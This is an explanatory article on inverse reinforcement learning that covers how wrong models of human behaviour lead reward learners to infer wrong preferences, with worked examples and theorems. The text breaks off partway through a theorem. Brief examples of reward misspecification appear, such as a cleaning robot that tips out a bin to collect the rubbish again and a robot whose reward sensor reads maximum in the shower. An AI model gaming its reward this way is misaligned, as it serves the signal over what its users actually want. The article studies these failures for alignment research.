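# Wrong models of human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning and reward learning

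## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and how the model of the human can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. It produces a reward function, which represents those wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000. Economists had independently developed very similar mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

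IRL is attractive because people can often do a task well, such as scrambling an egg, without being able to write down a reward function for it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Reward learning, the wider term, covers inferring rewards from any human signal. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) include demonstrations, comparisons between two options, a push on a robot's arm, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. Every reward learning method needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. Some authors call it a behavioural model or a planner.

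### Behaviour in a Markov decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For a car, the states might be its positions and headings, and the actions might be the signals to the wheel and pedals. A policy π gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now.

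Most human models use one further quantity, Q*(s,a). This is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

An observer sees a person's policy, or samples from it, but never sees the reward function R. Behaviour depends on both what the person wants and how they turn wants into actions, so the observer has to assume something about how they act to infer what they want. In a 2017 essay that is an early statement of the whole problem, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will conclude that they wanted something other than a drink, perhaps a walk, while a learner that allows for ignorance can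 conclude from the same trip that they wanted a drink at the café.

### The three standard human models

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three models that underlie most IRL algorithms. The oldest is optimality, in which the person takes only actions with the highest Q*(s,a). If a driver takes the slower of two turnings even once, a learner using this model must conclude that the slower turning is at least as good as the other.

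Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

Better actions are more likely, and β sets how much more. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows the model approaches optimality. With two options one unit apart, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Taking logarithms gives the relation that the learner inverts:

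ln[P(a|s) / P(a′|s)] = β[Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a′)]

The log-odds of choosing one action over another are thus proportional to the difference in their values. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, if we know only that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin ε of the best available, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

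On the third model, maximal causal entropy, the person maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[Σ γᵗ (R + αH(π))]

Here H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α is the weight on that bonus. The resulting policy again has an exponential form, with action probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), but Q is now "soft": α ln Σ exp(Q/α) replaces the maximum over next actions. The two exponential models coincide, with β = 1/α, for a single choice with nothing to follow, but they differ when the agent has later choices to plan for. For example, if a state offers two actions worth 1 each, its ordinary value is 1, but its soft value at α = 1 is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. An agent of this third kind will therefore give up some reward to reach states with many decent options.

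The models also differ in what the randomness in choices represents. Rawat and Rust point out that in the Boltzmann rule on Q*, it represents error in optimising. In the economists' version of the soft model, the person always picks the best option, but the reward has a component the analyst cannot observe. This version gives the same choice probabilities as the entropy model.

### Comparisons in the training of language models

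Developers of language models usually collect comparisons, because annotators find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to turn these labels into a reward, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Jeon and colleagues generalise this connection by applying the same exponential formula to demonstrations and comparisons. They treat a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced, and a comparison as a choice from the two on the screen. The formula's weaknesses also carry over to comparisons. If annotators tend to click on the longer answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, the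 fitted reward will treat length as valuable.

### Wrong rewards, wrong human models and plain ambiguity

The word "misspecification" has two uses in this literature. In one, a designer writes down the wrong reward, for instance by rewarding a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it collects, so that it gains by tipping out the bin and collecting the rubbish again. In the other, a learner infers the reward from human behaviour and gets it wrong because its model of the human is false. Researchers took up reward learning to escape the first problem, but Milli and Dragan (2019) warn in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it may only replace it with the second, and that specifying the human could be at least as hard as specifying the objective. The term "misspecified human model" refers only to the second problem, and means a human model that differs from the rule that actually produced the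 behaviour.

A false model is also different from ambiguity, which remains even when the human model is exactly right. Doubling every reward does not change which policies are optimal. Under the Boltzmann model, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a learner that does not know β can recover rewards only up to scale. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only differences in reward.

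Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the −Φ(s′) added at the next, which is discounted by γ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of demonstrations in one environment can therefore distinguish R from R′. They propose observing the same expert under several transition functions. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different ones can be enough.

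Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of how loosely behaviour constrains the reward. If the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the soft model (with α = 1) reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, whatever those probabilities are. This reward is generally not the true one, so a perfect fit is poor evidence that a learner has found what the person wants.

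Skalse and Abate distinguish ambiguity from error by comparing the rule g, by which the true reward R* produces behaviour, with the rule f that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). If f and g are the same, R* is always among the rewards that satisfy this equation, and the remaining uncertainty is ambiguity. If f and g differ, R* may not be among them.

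### A worked example: salad and cake

Suppose a person values salad one unit above cake. At the moment of choice, temptation adds 2.4 units to the appeal of cake, so cake is 1.4 units more appealing than salad. With β = 1, the person takes cake with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%.

A learner with the Boltzmann model has no term for temptation. It sees odds of four to one and inverts the log-odds relation:

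value of cake − value of salad = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The learner infers roughly the right size for the gap but the wrong sign, so an assistant that acted on this reward would stock the fridge with cake.

More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward. Suppose it compares two hypotheses under the Boltzmann model, the false one that cake is worth 1.39 more than salad and the true one that salad is worth 1 more than cake. Eight cakes in ten meals favour the false hypothesis by about 460 to 1, and eighty in a hundred favour it by more than 10²⁶ to 1. Correcting the error requires a different model of the human. If the model included the temptation, which adds 2.4 to the appeal of cake, the same four-to-one odds would give salad an advantage of 2.4 − 1.39, or about 1.

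An error in β is much milder. If a person feels no temptation, follows the Boltzmann rule, and takes cake 80% of the time because they like it, a learner that assumes β = 2 infers a reward gap of 0.69, and one that assumes β = 0.5 infers 2.77. The gap is ln 4 divided by the assumed β, so no positive β can reverse it. The same holds over many steps, since multiplying R by a constant multiplies Q* by that constant. Villin and colleagues find something similar for their own method, whose guarantees still hold when the assumed noise level is wrong, but with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. An error in β is this mild only if one β governs every choice. If a person chooses more carefully about food than about money, a learner with a single β will get the direction of each preference right but may misjudge which matters more.

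### How people depart from the models

In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of their theorems, Skalse and Abate (2023) acknowledge that no human model will ever be free of error outside very narrow domains. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe several of the departures below.

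- Myopic people plan only a few steps ahead, and settle for a small reward nearby because they never consider the large one further off.
- Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, and then take the $100 when the day comes, a reversal that no fixed discount factor produces.
- People hold false beliefs about the world, as with the closed café, or a drug that someone takes without knowing that it does not work.
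- Overconfident people think the likeliest outcome is likelier than it is, and so take the short path along the edge of a hazard.
- Some actions that a learner takes to be available are not, and it may then infer that the person dislikes them.
- People who know that a robot is watching may teach instead of simply doing. In Milli and Dragan's example, a person for whom grass and pavement are equally good always walks on the grass, to signal that grass is allowed.
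- People may still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering a taste for thrillers.

Modelling a bias helps only if it is the right one. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate reward might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

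Steinhardt and Evans simulated a small example of this kind of problem. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort, and she puts it off until the last day. One learner modelled Alice as optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the final day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because its model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A second learner, whose model allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

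A learner can predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong reward. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A learner that infers the goal but gets small details of the plan wrong can easily score lower, in which case training that rewards only prediction selects the wrong reward.

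The second learner in Alice's case did better because its designers had given it a suitable bias to consider. They could not have simply left it to infer the human model from data along with the reward, because without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour can separate the two. Shah and colleagues credit the proof of this to Armstrong and Mindermann in 2018.

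## The proof that behaviour and simplicity do not separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that knows the environment and a person's exact policy, so it can predict every action. The learner still has to divide that policy into what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions.

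Paul Christiano had described much the same puzzle in 2015 as the "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open. He argued that better prediction does not solve it, because a perfect model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can leave them out. He thought that simple error models could be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

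### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R has values between −1 and 1. The planner p maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

A small example has two states, lunch and evening, which alternate, and two actions, salad and cake. The person always picks salad at lunch and cake in the evening. Suppose they value salad at 1 and cake at 0 at both meals, but temptation adds 1.5 to the appeal of cake in the evening. The planner p then picks the food with the higher reward at lunch, but in the evening it adds 1.5 to the reward for cake before comparing the two. The choice of food doesn't affect later meals, so the best policy for any reward function is to pick the food with the higher reward at each meal, which for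 this person is salad both times.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. The person in the example might therefore love cake, hate it or not care about food at all. Watching the person in more environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, but it doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity, because a planner can still produce the observed behaviour in each new environment.

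### At least half of the worst possible regret

An assistant could still look for a policy that is tolerable whatever the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on this approach for a related problem, in which an agent receives a reward signal that may be false in any way. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor gives the maximum reading in the shower. The robot cannot tell whether that reading is false or whether the false one is the reading it gets for baking cakes.

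Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour by treating the observed policy as a corrupted version of the optimal one. For any policy σ that the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

where Reg(σ, R) is the regret of σ when the true reward is R. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. In the example, let R₁ give 1 to salad and −1 to cake at both meals. A day's menu that earns V under R₁ earns −V under −R₁. The best menu earns 2 in either case, so the two regrets are 2 − V and 2 + V, which always add up to 4. At least one of them is 2 or more, and 4 is the largest regret possible in a day. An assistant that tosses a coin at each meal has an expected regret of at most 2, and no menu has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar case with two states, only one of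 which is rewarding. An agent that does not know which one it is can do no better than alternate between them, and so loses half of the attainable value.

This bound is about the worst case. An assistant could do better on average if it had good reason to think some rewards likelier than others. To update on behaviour, however, it needs

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners, and behaviour does not supply the prior P(p). Everitt and colleagues say that their own result is unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between the signal and the truth. Researchers usually escape theorems of this kind by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, as Occam's razor recommends. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is the argument that this escape fails here.

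### Why the wrong pairs are simple

The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million sevens has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly does not. A learner with a simplicity prior weights each hypothesis by roughly 2 to the power of minus its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. All compatible pairs fit the behaviour equally well, so their relative weights depend only on the prior.

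For any compatible pair, applying p to R gives the policy π in one step, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three "degenerate" pairs from π with very little extra code.

- The indifferent pair (p_π, 0) has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that returns π for any reward. Its program is the program for π plus an instruction to ignore the input.
- The greedy pair (p_g, R_π) has a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which needs only a short loop over the actions.
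- The anti-greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π) adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Negating both the planner and the reward in the true pair (p, R) also leaves the policy π unchanged. If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of a reward and then applies p, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The table applies all of this to the example.

| Pair | Lunch reward (salad, cake) | Evening reward (salad, cake) | How the planner chooses | Best menu for this reward |
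|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair (p, R) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest reward, with 1.5 added to cake in the evening | Salad, salad |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Salad then cake, whatever the reward | Any |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | Salad, cake |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | Cake, salad |
| Reversed (−p, −R) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Reverses the reward, then chooses as p does | Cake, cake |

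All five pairs predict the same meals, but for every possible menu, at least one pair recommends it. Rawat and Rust use a logarithmic reward to reproduce any behaviour. Their reward is a version of the greedy pair's reward for a person whose choices are noisy, because it also rewards the person for doing what they do.

### What the propositions establish

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A contrived language could encode the true pair as the single symbol "0", making it the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "c-reasonable" languages, in which turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or reversing its signs, adds at most c to its complexity.

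By Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs in such a language are within c of the simplest compatible pair in complexity. The proof runs the simplest pair to get π, then builds a degenerate pair from π, which by definition adds at most c to the complexity. By Proposition 8, the complexity of (−p, −R) is within c of that of (p, R). Reversing the signs a second time restores the original pair, so neither can be much more complex than the other.

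These proofs depend heavily on the definition of a reasonable language, but the definition is fair because ordinary programming languages express a minus sign, a comparison and a loop in a few characters. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy does, and the other two degenerate pairs can run almost as fast if the planner can read the reward's source code. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, also fails, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial half.

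### The conjecture that the true pair is more complex

The propositions show that wrong pairs are simple. Occam's razor clearly favours them only if the right pair is more complex, which the paper conjectures (Conjecture 9) but does not prove. A "reasonable" pair here means one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that formally defining this would probably already solve the problem, so their case is mostly qualitative.

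Part of the case is that human biases are very detailed. Ariely and colleagues found in 2004 that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring. A true planner must include the exact size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every action is a mistake.

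Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the policy does not settle these details, because people disagree about them even when they see the same behaviour. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring what people want from how they behave, and have not found one.

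These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. They do not establish this, because human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might work by running something like p on something like R. The program for π inside each degenerate pair would then contain the true pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true one. This is consistent with Proposition 7, which only places the degenerate pairs close to the minimum. The long failure to find a rule is not strong evidence either, since nobody has searched through all possible programs in order of length.

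The best answer to this objection is that the true pair determines the size of the person's mistakes in every state as well as the policy, so its program must be long enough to generate both. The conjecture can fail only if some short calculation recovers the size of the mistakes from the policy. In the meals example none does, because any temptation above 1 produces the same choices, so the program has to specify the figure of 1.5 separately. This makes the conjecture plausible for real people but does not prove it.

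The argument might also seem to apply to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and that division has degenerate versions too, such as a single "law" that lists every event. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the 2018 paper, explains part of the difference. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data can separate them, but people can use either one to predict. An assistant that acts on a reward can't use just any reward that fits the behaviour, as the menus in the table show. Physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened from a different starting point, which a list of events can't tell them. But they can set up new starting points in experiments, whereas nobody can give a person a different reward function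 and see what policy the planner returns.

The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest, (−p, −R) would be at most c more complex. A learner might slightly prefer the version without the extra minus signs, but which version that is depends on whether the language's basic operation picks the largest number or the smallest.

### Normative assumptions

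A rule against planners that seek low rewards removes both of the pairs with minus signs, and two further rules could remove the indifferent and greedy pairs. Other wrong pairs would remain, such as one that is indifferent at lunch and greedy in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which it cannot derive from observation. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so on this view they must already share such assumptions.

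The later post *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as anything that can distinguish two pairs that produce the same policy. One of its examples is the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. Suppose the person who eats salad at lunch and cake in the evening says every morning that they regret the cake, but never says they regret the salad. If their stated regrets are accurate and complete, salad was the better choice at lunch and cake was the worse choice in the evening. Only the true pair, of the five in the table, agrees with this. Without the assumption, the complaint about the cake is another action in the policy, and the indifferent planner reproduces it too. The assumption also needs limits, because people sometimes express regret only to be polite, and a full account of when to believe them could be as complicated as the biases it replaces.

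Another kind of assumption is about how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If an observer could read her decision procedure, it might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, or it might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. The first version suggests that she wants money, and the second that she wants to flatter Bob. These inferences assume that the quantities in the procedure are labelled correctly, but a human brain has no such labels.

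### Preferences and beliefs in economics

Economists face a narrower version of the problem. They usually assume that people maximise expected reward, which fixes much of the planner, but people may still have false beliefs about the results of their actions. Rawat and Rust explain that a policy generally contains too little information to determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. With two states and two actions, the policy consists of two probabilities, one for each state, but there are nine unknowns: the discount factor, four rewards and four beliefs about the next state.

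The most common remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition function, which researchers can estimate from data. This is a normative assumption in the sense above, because it distinguishes between explanations that fit the same behaviour. It can be false, as it is for the traveller who sets out for a closed café.

When researchers know the reward, they can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' choices of serve direction then show how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Shah and colleagues similarly use tasks with known rewards to learn a planner from data.

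*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that knowing an AI system's goal, and that it is perfectly rational, may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In one example, a medical AI knows the effects of two treatments on its current patients. An observer who sees all of its decisions and their results cannot tell which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, because two different internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen but favour different treatments.

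If researchers know both the beliefs and the discount factor, they can recover the rewards by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. With two states and two actions, this leaves two unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, and the equations have a single solution. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues (2026) use stopping as the anchor, because readers can always stop reading, and set its reward to zero. Yao and colleagues (2024) relied on extra data instead, and showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factor. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the estimated rewards are wrong, and its predictions of what people will do when conditions change may be wrong too.

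## Theorems on how much error in the human model an inferred reward can tolerate

A normative assumption can be useful without being exactly right if small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Whether they do depends on what counts as a small error, and theorists have reached almost opposite conclusions.

Skalse and Abate call the learner's assumed rule f robust to the person's actual rule g if, for any true reward R*, every reward R_H that satisfies f(R_H) = g(R*) is equivalent to R*. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, which is enough if the assistant can find an optimal policy. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the assistant can only find a suboptimal policy.

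Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution turns one into the other. Redistribution changes the rewards for the next states an action can lead to but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads to each of two states half the time, adding 5 to the reward for one and subtracting 5 from the reward for the other leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged.

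### Errors that the standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | When the learner gets the optimal policies right | When it gets the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only when the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | When the person takes every action with positive probability and the likeliest actions are always the optimal ones | When the only error is in β |
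| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | When the only error is in the weight α |

The optimality model is fragile because the learner uses only the set of actions the person takes in each state. If that set differs from the set of optimal actions, R_H has the wrong optimal policies. Even when the sets match, they do not show how much worse the other actions are, so they cannot determine the full ranking of policies.

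The Boltzmann model does better because the learner treats ln P(a|s)/β as the value of an action, up to a constant for each state, and so considers the person's most frequent action the best. If that action is always optimal, the other actions can have any positive probabilities without changing the optimal policies (Theorem 3.1). For example, a person who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random does not follow the Boltzmann rule, but a learner that assumes the rule still finds the right optimal policies. The theorem requires positive probabilities because the Boltzmann model cannot produce a zero, though Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms would treat a zero as a small probability.

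The person who values salad one unit above cake, but takes cake 80% of the time, violates the theorem's main condition, because the most likely action is not the optimal one. If the temptation were 0.5 instead of 2.4, the person would take salad 62% of the time, and the learner would correctly infer that salad is better, but by 0.5 instead of 1. The Boltzmann model is still not robust to this smaller temptation, because robustness has to hold for every possible reward. Someone with the same temptation who values salad only 0.3 above cake would take cake 55% of the time, and the learner would wrongly infer that cake is better.

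A wrong ranking of policies can matter even when the inferred optimal policy is right. Suppose a person values salad 1 unit above cake and a cheap train 2 units above an expensive one, and chooses with β = 3 for food and β = 1 for travel. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of 3 and 2. It correctly recommends salad and the cheap train, but if it has time to arrange only one of them, it arranges the salad, even though the person would gain more from the cheap train.

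The standard models are not robust to one another either. Suppose one road leads to a single restaurant worth 1.5, and another leads to two restaurants worth 1 each. A person who follows the causal entropy model with α = 1 gives the second road a soft value of 1.69 and takes it 55% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model wrongly concludes that the second road is better.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

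The equivalence criterion does not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. In 2023 Skalse and Abate showed that no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function, but they presumed that a small error in either would leave the ranking of policies roughly right. To test this, they needed a measure of distance between rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the sum of squared differences as a measure of the distance between two reward tables because it does not track the ranking of policies. If salad and cake are worth (1, 0) in one table and (100, 0) in another, the squared distance is 9,801, but both tables favour salad. The tables (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.0002 apart but favour different foods.

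They use a STARC metric instead, from a family that Skalse and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. It compares two rewards in three steps:

1. From all the versions of a reward that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

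The table (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5) and then (0.71, −0.71). The salad and cake learner's table of (0, 1.39) becomes (−0.71, 0.71), so its STARC distance from the true reward is 1, the largest possible. An error in β alone gives a distance of 0. A reward under which all policies are equally good is at distance 0.5 from any reward under which some policies are better than others.

The main justification for the STARC distance is that it bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose an assistant switches from one policy to another that the learnt reward ranks at least as high. The largest possible loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two positive constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

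### Small errors with large effects

Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper is about people whose policies are always within some small distance δ of the model's prediction. It applies to every human model in which small changes to the reward make small changes to the policy, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models. However small δ is, none of these models guarantees a STARC distance below 1 between the inferred reward and the true one.

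The simplest counterexample is a person who is nearly indifferent between salad and cake. With β = 1, someone who values salad 0.01 above cake chooses salad 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have some fixed overall size does not help, because the reward tables (1000.01, 1000) and (1000, 1000.01) are both large and give the same percentages.

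This result is less serious than it looks, because a wrong choice lowers this person's reward by only 0.01 per meal. STARC rates the error as the largest possible because it ignores the scale of rewards. If the gap in reward between the foods were known to be at least 1, the learner would predict that the person chooses the preferred food at least 73% of the time, and a small change in behaviour could not hide which food that is.

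The result on discount factors is more serious, because the losses can be large. Take a reward R and its shaped version R′ = R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which a learner that assumes γ₁ cannot distinguish from R. Now rewrite R′ in terms of a different discount factor, γ₂:

R′ = R + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for γ₂, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The last term is a real reward for arriving in s′, and it equals 10 when γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and Φ(s′) = 1000.

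Suppose a person can walk home directly or through a café, and Φ is 1000 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Shaping with a discount factor of 0.99 adds 990 to the reward for the step into the café and subtracts 1000 from the reward for the step out. If the person also discounts by 0.99, these changes cancel, because 990 − 0.99 × 1000 = 0. If the person discounts by 0.98, the café route gains 990 − 0.98 × 1000 = 10. A direct route that was better by 5 before shaping is then worse by 5 under R′.

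An assistant that plans with 0.98 may therefore take either route, depending on which of the two rewards the learner returned. Planning with 0.99 does not solve the problem, because if people act on a discount factor of 0.98, swapping the two factors in the calculation gives two people who behave identically but whose rewards favour different routes at 0.99. The learner receives the same policy in both cases, so it cannot be right about both people.

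Theorem 4 generalises this to any human model that potential shaping does not affect, and to any environment in which actions influence the next state. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the model cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. A learner that ignored the data and returned a reward of zero everywhere would do as well in the worst case. Making the two discount factors closer does not help, because a larger Φ can offset the smaller difference. For example, a difference of 0.0001 with Φ = 100,000 also adds 10. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

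Theorem 5 gives the same limit for a wrong transition function, and its proof uses redistribution instead of shaping. Suppose an action leads to either of two states, each with probability 0.5. Adding 1000 to the reward for one state and subtracting 1000 from the reward for the other does not change the expected reward. If the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the same adjustment changes the expected reward by 20.

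When the error in the transition function is larger, the rewards do not need to be extreme. In another of their examples, an agent that tries to move right on a slippery grid is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an agent that believes the floor is slippery behaves the same under either. On a dry floor, where only the straight move happens, going right earns a positive reward under the first function and a negative one under the second.

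### A bound that shrinks as the model improves

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters θ, such as the value of reaching one goal, and measure the error in the inferred θ by its squared distance from the true θ. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actions. This is 0 when the true and assumed policies are the same.

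Their Theorem 2 is a negative result for environments with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset in such an environment, they construct a person whose policy is as close as desired to the assumed one but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The construction raises the person's action probabilities only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. In their example, actions run from 0 to 1, and the person prefers low actions but greatly overvalues those in a tiny interval around 1. If the only action in the dataset is 1, the learner infers a preference for high actions. According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half of the largest possible. That figure is too high for a learner whose estimate is in the middle of the range, since the squared error can then be at most a quarter of the largest possible, but the error is still large.

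Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias around the dataset. This is a good reason to discount it, since the slivers have so little total probability that a new set of demonstrations from the same person would almost never fall in them.

Their Theorem 3 is positive:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)]

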